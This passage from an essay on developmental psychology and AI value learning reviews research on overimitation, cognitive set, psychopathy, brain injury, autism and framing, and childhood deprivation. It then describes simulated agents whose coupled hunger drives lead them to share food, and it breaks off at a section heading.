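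Adults also overimitate, even outside the laboratory. In *Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016), a researcher posed as a visitor to Edinburgh Zoo and used a clear puzzle box that stood among the zoo's other games. While a real visitor was close by, she went through the useless steps at the top, opened the door, took out a note and laughed at it. She then put everything back and walked away. Of the 100 people who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed some or all of the useless steps, compared with 18 of the 121 who got it out without seeing a demonstration. Adults copied about as much as children. Of the 84 who copied, 78 also moved the bolt the same way the researcher had, whether by pushing or dragging it.

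### Bonobos, chimpanzees and dogs

Bonobos resemble chimpanzees in this respect. In an experiment by Clay and Tennie, no bonobo copied a useless action, although most children did. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* (Huber, Popovová and colleagues, 2018) reports that result, along with its own test of 60 pet dogs. Some owners got down on their hands and knees, touched a blue dot and a yellow dot on the wall with their noses, and then nosed open a sliding door with sausage behind it. Others opened the door before touching the dots, or did only one of the two.

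Of the 45 dogs that saw their owners touch the dots, 22 touched at least one, compared with 2 of the 15 that had seen only the door. This is weak evidence of imitation, because a dog may go to a dot just because its owner showed an interest in it. Only two dogs copied the whole sequence exactly. Dogs with more training copied more, and Huber and colleagues suspect that many treated the test as a game with their owner. In an earlier experiment with a puzzle box, 75% of dogs and 54% of dingoes used a useless lever on their first try, and about half of the animals were still using it after four tries. But a dog may not be able to tell that a lever does nothing.

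Apes can copy wastefully in other situations, even though nobody has found them overimitating. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, review a case in which healthy chimpanzees copied the odd way a companion scratched after a snare had crippled its hands. They also describe an experiment in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans preferred a less efficient method, which earned them half the reward, if the demonstrator had first signalled that it was worth watching. Among wild chimpanzees, newcomers tend to drop their old habits for those of the group they join, and this conformity can stop better techniques from spreading.

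### Three explanations for copying useless steps

People may copy useless steps because they are mistaken about what causes what. A child who assumes that adults act for a reason may conclude that poking the top hole must help, even if the child can't see how. Whiten and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind for the zoo visitors, who had no reason to please a stranger who had already walked away. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) offers some support. Children copied more when the demonstrator used the same tool for the useless action and the useful one, perhaps because they assumed that anything done with a useful tool was useful too. However, the useless actions also differed between the two groups, which could explain the result.

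People may also copy because they want to get on with the demonstrator. In an experiment by Nielsen and Blank, four- and five-year-olds watched one adult do a task with useless steps and another do it without them. The children copied the useless steps if the adult who had performed them stayed in the room, but copied more selectively if only the other adult stayed.

Finally, people may treat the steps as a norm, the way the task ought to be done. Preschool children have protested when a puppet left out the useless steps, even if the puppet got the reward. Some insisted that a step was necessary but couldn't say why. Whiten and colleagues object that the adults in such experiments gave strong hints, for instance by telling the child to watch, whereas the researcher at the zoo gave none.

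Experiments with adults suggest that beliefs about cause can't fully explain why people copy useless steps. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, showed 31 students three demonstrations with five useless steps each and one with none. The students then performed an average of 3.2 useless steps if four different people had given the demonstrations, and 2.4 if two people had. An experimenter then told each student that a second box was for the next participant and asked them to check whether the reward was inside. With this box, the averages fell to 0.5 and 0.1. The students evidently knew how to get the reward without the useless steps and had been following the majority, or doing what they thought the experiment required.

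The zoo visitors copied even though they didn't know they were in an experiment, perhaps because they, unlike the students, hadn't seen anyone succeed by the quick method. In another of McGuigan and colleagues' experiments, adults who saw only the slow method performed 3.7 useless steps on average, while those who saw each method once performed 1.0. People may copy an unfamiliar procedure because they aren't sure which steps matter and, once they know, keep copying only if they have a social reason.

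If children overimitate because they misunderstand what the steps do, engineers could separate this error from learning values. An AI that understood the box better would skip the top hole and could still learn to say thank you. If children instead treat the steps as a norm, overimitation is part of learning values, because the same readiness to accept a rule without a reason could lead a child to insist on both poking the hole and taking turns. The child then isn't mistaken about the box, but the extra steps still take time.

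A wish to get on with people is harder to classify. Byrnes would build a drive for approval into an AI. An AI with that drive might perform a useless step to please someone, even if it knew exactly how the box worked. It might stop if people made clear they preferred the quick method.

### Copying a helper and a wrongdoer

If an AI learned values by copying, it would matter whether it copied good people more readily than bad ones. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tested whether five-year-olds do. While a group was colouring pictures, one adult tore up another's picture, and a third comforted the victim and gave her a new sheet. Either the wrongdoer or the helper then showed the child how to get a marble from a clear box, adding four useless actions such as clapping and pushing a lever. After the child had a turn, the other adult demonstrated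 the quick method, and the child tried again. Both adults left the room each time the child had a turn.

| | Average number of useless actions on the first turn | Average after seeing the quick method |
|---|---|---|
| **The wrongdoer showed the useless actions** | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| **The helper showed the useless actions** | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| **Nobody gave a demonstration** | 0.60 | (one turn only) |

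On the first turn, the children copied the wrongdoer and the helper to a statistically similar degree. Schleihauf and Hoehl think that children at first copy quickly and without much thought, and start to consider whom to copy once they learn there is more than one way to do the task. After seeing the quick method, the children taught by the helper still performed more useless actions than children who had seen no demonstration, but those taught by the wrongdoer no longer clearly did.

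The evidence that children became choosier is weak, because the two taught groups didn't differ significantly on the second turn, and copying didn't fall significantly more in one than in the other. The overall fall in copying is much clearer. Seeing an alternative made children drop useless actions, whoever had taught them.

Children who had just watched an adult be cruel still copied the adult's way of opening a box. That may be harmless, since a cruel person can still know how to open a box. But if an AI raised on examples copied everything first and thought about it later, it could also pick up a bad person's other habits, and would need some later occasion to question them.

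### Children who copy less

If children needed to overimitate to learn values, those who rarely overimitate should have trouble learning them. *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015) describes an experiment with two neighbouring peoples of the Central African Republic, the Aka, who hunt and gather, and the Ngandu, who farm. A man from the participant's own community demonstrated how to get a reward from a transparent puzzle box, using four useless actions and two useful ones. Among those who got the reward, 60% of Aka children aged four to seven used none of the useless actions, compared with 15% of Ngandu children and 11% of Aka adults. In earlier experiments with a similar box, every British child of about the same age had mainly copied.

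Aka children still grow up in a society with strong values, including sharing, equal respect and leaving others free to do as they wish. Adults rarely tell children what to do, although Sauciuc and Persson note that adults in such communities are more likely to deliberately teach the rules of sharing than most other things. Aka children may learn to share without copying procedures especially faithfully. But the test had only 15 successful Aka children, and it didn't measure how well they had learned to share. Aka adults do overimitate, perhaps because adolescents have to learn complicated crafts and take part in initiation ceremonies whose steps have no obvious purpose.

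San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal Australian children overimitate about as much as Western children. Berl and Hewlett point out that these communities have had long contact with Western societies, so the results don't show that overimitation is universal.

Children seem to show some concern for others, or at least some willingness to help, before they start copying useless steps. At 18 months, Warneken's toddlers were already helping adults whose hands were full. Overimitation seems to be largely absent until at least that age and develops by about the age of three. It could still matter for conventions and ceremonies, which children learn later.

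### Sticking to a rule when a shortcut appears

Cognitive set is a related habit, in which people keep using a learned method when a quicker one is available. Watzek, Pope and Brosnan's *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility* (2019) compared it in 60 students, 22 capuchins and 7 rhesus macaques. All of them learned to move a cursor on a screen to a striped square, then a dotted square, then a triangle. In 96 baseline trials, the triangle appeared only after the two squares. In 96 probe trials mixed in with these, the triangle was visible from the start, and going straight to it was correct.

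| | Number who finished training | Typical number of training trials | Used the shortcut in more than 5% of probe trials | Used it at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 56 | 56 | 39% | 2% |
| **Capuchins** | 20 | 2,316 | 100% | 70% |
| **Rhesus macaques** | 7 | 1,008 | 100% | 71% |

Every monkey had tried the shortcut by the eighth probe trial, while the people who used it at all typically first tried it around the forty-third. In an earlier and harder version of the task, baboons took the shortcut 99% of the time, while only 7.5% of people used it in more than 5% of trials.

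Watzek and colleagues suspected that people stick to the rule because they have better working memory, which makes a long sequence easier. They therefore made the long method easier to remember, expecting the monkeys to use it more, but the monkeys still preferred the shortcut. The researchers now think that people put the rule into words, learn it very quickly and then find it harder to replace. People also had less to gain from the shortcut, because they were already getting nearly everything right by the long method, and after using the shortcut they made more mistakes when they had to return to the rule. The monkeys found the long method difficult, so the shortcut helped them more.

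People can form this habit without copying anyone. The students worked out the sequence by trying squares and hearing whether they were right. But teaching may strengthen the habit. In the 1940s the psychologist Abraham Luchins taught people a long way to solve arithmetic puzzles and found that many kept using it when a one-step solution would do. When he showed them the short method, some complained, "You did not teach us that method." Watzek and colleagues suspect, as do later researchers, that schools encourage cognitive set by rewarding pupils for repeating one correct procedure.

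The cross-cultural evidence fits this idea but can't confirm it, because the groups compared differ in many ways besides schooling. Among the Himba, seminomadic people in Namibia, 60–70% failed to adopt the shortcut in the earlier version of the task, a smaller share than among American students. Children aged seven to ten at Zoo Atlanta were at least four times as likely as adults to take the shortcut, although more than half of the children didn't.

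### Seeing the shortcut and trying it

Many people probably see the shortcut but still use the long method. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022), in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, tracked the eyes of American students during the harder version of the task. Before carrying out the long method, the students looked at the triangle's position more often when the triangle was there. Only 7 of 67 used the shortcut in more than half of the trials that allowed it.

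The students then watched a short video twice. It showed the shortcut to 34 of them and the long method to the other 33. Afterwards, 24 of the 34 used the shortcut most of the time, compared with 3 of the 33. The other ten in the shortcut group hardly ever used it. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn think people assume that the best method at the start of a game will remain the best, and so see no reason to experiment. In another experiment, the advice "Don't be afraid to try something new" persuaded some students, but half kept to the long method.

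Learning from others was therefore the most effective way to break a habit that people had acquired on their own. Most of the students who wouldn't try the triangle themselves copied someone who did. People who copy readily can get stuck with a bad method if everyone nearby uses it, but they can also drop one as soon as somebody shows them a better one.

### Whether the cost comes from copying or from failing to revise

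Copying a useless step once is often a sensible bet. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability *p* that a step matters. Performing it takes *c* seconds, and leaving it out when it does matter loses *L* seconds. For a single use, copying is better if the expected loss from leaving the step out is greater than the expected saving:

$$pL > (1-p)c$$

With invented values of *p* = 0.1, *c* = 2 and *L* = 60, the expected loss is 6 seconds and the expected saving 1.8, so the person should copy. But someone who will use the box *n* times can leave the step out once, see what happens, and skip it from then on if it turns out to be useless. The test is worthwhile if

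$$n(1-p)c > pL$$

With the same values, trying a shortcut is worthwhile for anyone who expects to use the box at least four times. A zoo visitor who plays with a box once has good reason to copy everything, but a student with 96 chances to take a shortcut has good reason to try it early, and most students never did. This evidence suggests that people lose more by failing to revise what they learned than by copying it.

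An artificial learner could revise what it has learned more often than people do. Engineers could reward it for trying alternatives, or let it test them in simulation, where mistakes do little harm. If one copy of the system found that a step was useless, the others could drop it too. The system could still start by copying people. But a program that only learned to reproduce what people do would have no opportunity to discover useless steps. Even a program that learns from reward can settle on the first method that works if it stops exploring too soon.

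Norms are harder to revise safely than procedures. People can test a step in a procedure by leaving it out, and if they still get the marble, the step wasn't needed to get it. The same test doesn't work for promises, because getting the marble after breaking a promise doesn't show that promises are useless. A learner that dropped every rule it could break without losing its reward would soon have no values left. Some of the stubbornness that makes people keep poking the top hole may also help them keep their promises.

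An AI would therefore need to distinguish steps that serve a goal from rules that matter in their own right. Schleihauf and Hoehl cite evidence that three-year-olds already distinguish moral norms from arbitrary ones such as the rules of a game. An AI that could do the same might test its procedures freely and be far more cautious about dropping moral rules. If it wasn't sure which kind a rule was, keeping a pointless tap would usually waste a few seconds, while wrongly discarding a rule against lying could do serious harm. Caution wouldn't always be safer, though, because some norms people pass on are cruel.

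## People in whom moral concern and ability come apart

Most children learn to reason, to care about others and to make typical human mistakes over the same years, so ordinary childhoods can't show which of these depends on which. But some people reason well and care little about anyone else, and others hold ordinary moral values and are unusually hard to mislead by rewording a choice.

### What a dissociation proves

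After a stroke, some people understand speech but can hardly produce it, so understanding doesn't require fluent speaking. This single dissociation doesn't show that the brain handles the two separately, because speaking may just be harder, and any damage might disrupt the harder task first. Other stroke patients speak fluently but understand very little. Together, the two groups form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty can't explain, since speaking can't be both harder and easier than understanding.

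The most useful case would be someone who has a human value without the limitation that usually comes with it. Someone who reasons well but cares about nobody shows only that ability doesn't require concern, not that concern could persist in a mind without human limits.

A correlation, which measures how closely two traits rise and fall together across a group, is weaker evidence either way. Height and weight are strongly correlated, but some tall people are thin. Heart size probably has almost no correlation with chess skill, even though people need a heart to play. A third factor, such as childhood poverty, can also make two traits correlate when neither affects the other. Dissociations can mislead too, because researchers call a trait intact when their tests find nothing wrong, and a crude test or a small group can hide a real problem.

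### Psychopathic traits and intelligence

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, grandiosity, deceit and impulsiveness. People have these traits to varying degrees, so there is no sharp line between psychopaths and everyone else. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley included "good intelligence" in his influential 1941 description of psychopathy, and many fictional psychopaths since then, such as Hannibal Lecter, have been brilliant.

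Real ones are less impressive. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, combined 94 studies of psychopathy and related disorders, with 46,784 people in all. They correlated intelligence with psychopathy as a whole and with its parts:

| Traits | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| All psychopathic traits | −0.07 |
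| Impulsive and antisocial behaviour | −0.09 |
| Interpersonal and emotional traits together | 0.01 |
| Interpersonal traits alone, such as charm and manipulation | 0.14 |
| Emotional traits alone, such as lack of empathy and remorse | −0.16 |

The last row matters most, because lack of empathy and remorse comes closest to lack of concern for others. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a correlation of −0.16 means someone one standard deviation above average in callousness would score about 2.4 points below average. If callousness and intelligence both follow a bell curve, about 37% of people two standard deviations above average in callousness have above-average intelligence. The figures for the two narrowest groups of traits come from only about six to twelve samples, so they could change with more data.

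Intelligence tests don't measure everything that helps people reach their goals. *Executive functions in psychopathy*, another meta-analysis, covered planning and impulse control. People with psychopathic traits were slightly worse at both, but the deficits were associated with impulsive and antisocial traits. Interpersonal and emotional traits, such as boldness, were not associated with deficits, and some people with them did better than average.

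These correlations are weak enough to imply that a great many people are both callous and able. Judging from a few famous scientists, Byrnes likewise saw no obvious link between intelligence and kindness. Engineers therefore can't count on intelligence to make an AI kind. The results don't show whether a kind AI would have to be limited.

### Knowing right from wrong without caring

People with strong psychopathic traits might behave badly because they never learned what is wrong, or because they know and don't care. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) tested this with 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic clinic, 23 other offenders from the same clinic and 35 men with no convictions. Each man read 21 moral dilemmas and said whether he would do what each one described. Seven involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert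 a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. The other 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

Most people are far less willing to push the man than to flip the switch. In an online sample of 672 Dutch adults, average approval was 75% for impersonal harms and 37% for personal ones. All three groups of men showed the same pattern, with no significant differences between them. The psychopathic offenders did differ from the others in a stress test, where their cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise.

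With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. These offenders were on average more permissive than both other groups on eight of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would benefit other people, and on four of those eight the gap was between 20 and 40%. But the men's answers varied so much that these gaps could be due to chance. The experiment is also a poor example of high ability without concern, because Cima and colleagues had IQ scores for only seven of the psychopathic offenders, and those seven averaged 82.

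Larger samples show similar results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 27 samples with 4,376 people and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true figure may be lower than 0.14. They also pooled studies that asked people what matters to them when they judge an action, and found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether anyone suffered (a correlation of −0.26). These results fit the idea that people with more psychopathic traits know the rules about as well as others do but care less about what the rules protect.

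Moral concern and ability may not be completely separate in people with psychopathic traits. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything for the victim. When the researchers asked separately about causing fear and causing physical harm, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgements. In the experiment in *Beyond Trolleyology*, researchers asked some people whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with strong psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

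Age may also matter. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports more widespread abnormalities in moral reasoning among young offenders with psychopathic traits than among adults. Either their reasoning matures later or they learn to give the expected answers. However, the only two adolescent samples in Marshall and colleagues' analysis show the opposite pattern, so nobody can be confident how these traits affect moral learning in the young.

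A language model trained on millions of discussions of right and wrong could give normal answers to such dilemmas, as the Dutch offenders did, and its answers would be equally poor evidence of what it cares about.

### Frontal damage before and after an upbringing

Brain injuries can help us distinguish learning a value from acting on it, because an injury can happen before a person's upbringing or long after it. Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the front of the brain near the midline, often start making bad decisions and treating others badly, though they still know the rules and score normally on intelligence tests.

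In 1999 neurologists described two young adults who had damaged the front of the brain as babies. A vehicle had run over one of them at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with parents who gave them a lot of time, and their brothers and sisters turned out well. Yet both stole, lied, attacked people and showed no remorse. The woman was dangerously insensitive to her own baby's needs, and the man ignored his child.

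Both patients had normal intelligence, but unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. The neurologists measured their moral reasoning on a scale devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At its lowest stage people think mainly about avoiding punishment, in the middle they look to authority and other people's intentions, and at the top they appeal to general principles. Both were at the lowest stage, which is typical of a ten-year-old.

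Two cases are weak evidence, but Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues reviewed 27 studies in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (2021) and concluded that earlier damage tends to do more harm to moral thinking. One person in the review, injured at seven and tested at 33, was still at the lowest stage of Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning, while another, injured at 35 and tested at 40, was between the middle and the top. A larger comparison included eight people whose brain damage occurred by age 16 and six whose damage occurred after 33. The early group were more willing than others to break moral rules or hurt people for their own benefit, while the late group rejected such actions as firmly as healthy people did.

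Studies of children are less consistent. *Moral reasoning in children with focal brain insults to frontotemporal regions* found less mature moral reasoning in 15 patients aged eight to 16 than in healthy children. Lloyd and colleagues include three studies of head injuries in young people. Two of them, with groups of 25 and 43, found less mature reasoning, and the third, with a group of 25, found no difference.

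Children usually recover from brain injuries better than adults do. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests two reasons why injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex could be an exception. The region may help people link a situation with its emotional tone, and someone injured later can draw on links formed earlier. Other parts of the brain may also need signals from it to develop normally. Either way, people seem to need this region to acquire values, but they can keep much of what they learned if they lose it later.

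Several studies in Lloyd and colleagues' review found that adults with this damage were more willing than others to approve of personal harms, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to save others. Their everyday conduct suffers more than their answers to moral questions. Similarly, if an engineer gave an AI social drives during training and then removed them, the AI might still be able to state its values but no longer follow them. Balogh removed the "mother" network after training without this happening, but only because a fixed veto remained in place.

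The early cases separate moral concern from ability only partly. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites evidence that earlier damage causes worse moral problems and milder cognitive ones, but the cognitive problems are still present. Both of the 1999 patients did poorly on a puzzle that requires planning, and in a gambling game they kept choosing cards that paid well at once but lost money in the long run. From the age of three, the girl hardly responded to punishment. The damage may have impaired a general ability to learn from consequences, and moral learning along with it. Nothing in these cases suggests that the patients would have become kinder if they had been more limited.

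Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region people need to form new memories, has almost the opposite effect. In one study that Lloyd and colleagues review, 12 people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides judged moral dilemmas much as healthy people did. In another, five people with such damage were less willing than usual to accept personal harms. Memory and moral judgement can therefore fail separately. But the 12 patients were injured between the ages of 22 and 59, after decades of normal learning, so their cases can't show that a child with such poor memory could learn values.

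### Autistic adults and framing

Autistic adults offer a better test of whether human values can come with less human bias. Suppose an experimenter gives someone £50 and offers a choice between a gamble and a sure option. Most people are less likely to gamble when the sure option is worded as "keep £20" than when it is worded as "lose £30", although both leave them with £20. In 2008 Benedetto De Martino and colleagues reported that the wording had less effect on autistic adults.

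*Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* replicated the finding. Many autistic people also have alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, which might have been the cause, so the researchers compared autistic adults with non-autistic adults who had similar levels of alexithymia. The autistic group still showed a smaller framing effect. Among the non-autistic adults, those who were better at sensing their own bodily signals were more affected by the wording. This fits Rosati and Hare's suggestion, from their work on apes, that feelings help produce some biases.

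Autistic people also tend to be less prone to the decoy effect. Shoppers who can't decide between a cheap camera and a good one may choose the good one if the shop adds a decoy, a third camera that is slightly worse than the good one and costs more. Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017), in *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, offered adults pairs of products with such decoys. Changing the decoy often reversed people's preferences, but less often among autistic participants. In the general population, people with more autistic traits were also somewhat less affected. The autistic participants took longer to decide, but this didn't account for their greater consistency.

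In 2021 Liron Rozenkrantz and colleagues reviewed such results under the name "enhanced rationality". The name fits some experiments better than others. In *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, autistic and non-autistic adults both repeated their choices more when they stood to win than when they stood to lose, so the frame affected both groups. The autistic adults were more consistent only in gambles for gains where neither option was better on average. Switching between such options loses nothing on average, so consistency there isn't necessarily a sign of better reasoning.

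Careful thought can also have drawbacks. *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* cites accounts by autistic people of freezing over daily decisions and of exhaustion from working through them slowly. If they rely less on quick judgements, they may need more time and effort to achieve their greater consistency, as Griffiths's account of mental shortcuts would predict. A machine with plenty of computing power could do this extra work more easily.

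Some of the samples are small and unrepresentative. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2015), in *Extending decision making competence to special populations*, gave a set of decision tests, including framing, to 15 autistic college students and presented the work as a pilot. Autistic people differ greatly from one another, and college students don't represent all of them. Still, other researchers have replicated the smaller framing effect, and the work on decoys makes it less likely that the result depends on one task.

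Autistic people have friendships, loyalties and moral convictions, and they learn their values in families and communities like other people. If their choices are less affected by wording and decoys, then learning human values doesn't require the usual amount of these biases. The argument would be stronger if researchers had measured concern for others and susceptibility to framing in the same participants. The experiments also don't show that autistic adults are free of these biases, so the argument only supports the possibility of reducing them.

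### When a deprived childhood harms both

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project shows how closely social and mental development can go together. Romania used to raise many abandoned children in institutions. The project recruited 136 of them from six institutions in Bucharest, at an average age of 22 months, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children*. The researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families and which would stay in the institutions. They also followed 72 children of the same age who lived with their own parents.

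Children were randomly assigned to go to a foster family or stay in an institution, so later differences between the two groups are good evidence of what foster care did. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* reports that institutions like these often had few carers for many children, kept rigid schedules and left children alone for long periods. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that at four and at four and a half, the fostered children had improved on cognitive tests but still scored well below children who had never lived in an institution. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that at 16 the fostered children were less irritable than those assigned to stay.

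The effect of staying may have been larger than these comparisons suggest. The researchers didn't prevent anyone from leaving, and many of the children assigned to stay later moved to families. By the age of 12, the children had spent from 4 to 100% of their lives in institutions. The project also lost touch with some of them, and *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*, which tested language at about 18, included 89 of the original 136.

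Social and cognitive harm can occur together without one causing the other. The institutions deprived children of conversation, play and affection at once, and each loss could have done separate damage. However, *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* argues that some of the children's later depression and social problems came from a weakness in associative learning, which is learning what goes with what, such as which signal comes before a reward. If that is right, an early weakness in a basic way of learning had social effects years later, as it may have done in the two people with early frontal damage.

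The project's results provide little evidence about concern for others, because a depressed or irritable teenager may care deeply about people. But they suggest that human social and mental development support each other. Better care improved the children's cognitive scores, so there was no sign that children lost ability as they gained socially. If something similar holds for artificial learners, a good upbringing could make an AI more capable rather than limit it.

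### Moral reasoning and mental growth

Moral reasoning also tends to improve as children's thinking matures. *Intelligence and Moral Development* quotes the view that deciding which rules and policies would serve a shared aim is "a difficult intellectual challenge". Kohlberg's scale is likely to show this link because it scores the reasons people give. A child who comforts a crying friend but can explain only that hitting gets people into trouble would score low, while a callous lawyer might score high.

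Behaviour has a weaker link with intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that intelligence correlated at −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on persistent bad conduct, and at −0.11 with conduct disorder, which doctors diagnose in children. The correlation with oppositional defiant disorder, which involves frequent defiance of adults, was slightly positive, at 0.06. More intelligent people may foresee the consequences of their actions more easily, or they may have more to lose.

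Acting well on a value takes some ability. A person who wants to help someone having a heart attack has to recognise what is happening, and Conitzer's imaginary humans let their ants die because they had never studied disease. So moral development may depend partly on ability, even if the wish to help doesn't. This suggests that a more capable AI with the same concern for people would be better at helping them, and it gives no reason to keep an AI at a human level of ability.

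### Whether infants prefer helpers

If concern for others appeared before children had learned much, it would be easier to separate from what they learn later. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed six- and ten-month-old infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. A second puppet pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Most of the infants later reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that people are born able to judge others by how they treat third parties.

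*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced happily when it reached the top, so infants might have liked the helper because they associated it with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* with experiments that set bouncing against social cues. She concluded that the infants' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, which let them tell what it was trying to do.

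Researchers then had trouble reproducing the preference itself. In a related experiment with a puppet trying to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to repeat this result, the first of which followed the original method as closely as possible. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper in the hill experiment, even though Hamlin had given the researchers detailed advice. With only 32 infants, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so this result alone doesn't rule out a modest preference.

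Kelsey Lucca and colleagues ran a much larger test across many laboratories and didn't reproduce the preference either. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* lists their study among several failures, but reports that its own infants looked preferentially at the helper. Those infants watched a different scene, involving a ball, and the researchers measured where they looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be a more sensitive measure, or the ball scene may produce a stronger effect. But an infant may look longer at a puppet for many reasons, so looking is weaker evidence of approval than reaching.

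Infants may favour helpers from early on, but the original experiments are no longer strong evidence of this. Even a reliable preference would not amount to concern, since infants might prefer helpers because they are useful to be near. Warneken's finding that 18-month-olds opened doors for adults is better evidence of a wish to help. But by that age, people have looked after them for a year and a half, so they could have learned much of their helpfulness.

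### One kind of brain

Everyone in these studies had a human brain and a human lifespan. Comparing humans with one another cannot show whether caring about people depends on some limit that all humans share.

Early helplessness may be such a limit. The children in the Bucharest institutions were as helpless as any others, yet many had social difficulties, so helplessness without good care isn't enough for healthy social development. We can't tell from the project whether helplessness is necessary, because every child in it, including those who grew up with their own parents, started life unable to survive alone.

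Adults still need other people for food and medical care, however clever or callous they are. A correlation of −0.16 between callousness and intelligence therefore cannot predict how much an agent would care about others if it had never needed anyone.

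## Artificial learners given human-like needs, concepts or childhoods

An engineer can choose which human features a learner has, unlike someone who studies people. Several researchers have built small learners with one human feature each and measured the effect. Some gave their agents bodily needs, some supplied human judgements of which actions are similar, and others trained language models on as little language as a child hears or with a memory that fades.

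### Agents that have to eat

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave simulated agents a need for food. Each agent has an energy level and a preferred level, and its drive, *D*, measures how far it is from balance. Its reward at each step is the fall in that drive, multiplied by a constant:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

An agent therefore earns reward by restoring its balance, as a hungry animal does by eating. Biologists call this kind of self-regulation homeostasis.

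The first simulated world imitates an experiment in which capuchins shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, controls the food, and its partner can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The possessor can eat the food to make its own energy high or pass it to make its partner's energy high. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

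Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor. The first responded only to its own energy. The second could also observe the partner's energy. The third could not observe it, but half of the partner's drive counted as its own:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The fourth had both the observation and this coupling. Only the two coupled versions learned to keep the partner fed, and observing the partner's hunger made no difference by itself.

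This follows from the size of the drive in the simulation, which is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. Passing the food brings a 10% risk that the possessor's own energy will fall, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. An uncoupled possessor gets nothing in return, however clearly it can see the partner's state. A coupled one gains half of the partner's relief, or about 1.47, so it does better by passing.

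The possessor that was coupled to its partner but couldn't observe it passed food far too often, because it had no information about when the partner needed any. The possessor that was coupled and could also observe its partner passed food more selectively. In this case, more information made the helping less clumsy without weakening the motive to help.

The result held in two more demanding worlds. In one, the food lay at one end of a row of five squares and the partner was stuck at the other, so the possessor had to fetch the food and carry it to the partner without eating it. In the other, both agents roamed an open field, and either could have an accident or run so low on energy that it couldn't move until the other fed it. Coupled agents learned to bring food to a stranded partner, but uncoupled agents didn't, and their runs ended early.

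Agents in the open field depended on each other, but dependence alone didn't lead them to help. The test was weak, though, because an agent could expect an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the learning procedure gave a reward 500 steps away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. A more far-sighted agent might have learned to keep its partner alive for its own benefit.

### Reading hunger from an expression

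In these first experiments, the simulation gave the possessor its partner's true energy level. Yoshida and Man then withheld that information and had each agent display an expression instead, a set of five numbers that a fixed rule produced from the agent's energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same method to its partner's expressions.

In the row of squares, runs lasted an average of about 2,150 steps when the agent was coupled to its estimate of the partner's energy, about 2,800 when it could also observe the estimate, and about 340 when it could only observe it. When the agent had not learned to interpret expressions, runs lasted about 1,630 steps with coupling alone and about 1,180 with both coupling and observation.

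The method works because both agents express hunger in the same way. An AI built very differently from a person couldn't learn to read human faces by studying itself. Engineers could instead train it on labelled examples of human expressions, so having a human-like body is probably just one of several ways to learn this skill.

### A switch from eating to sharing

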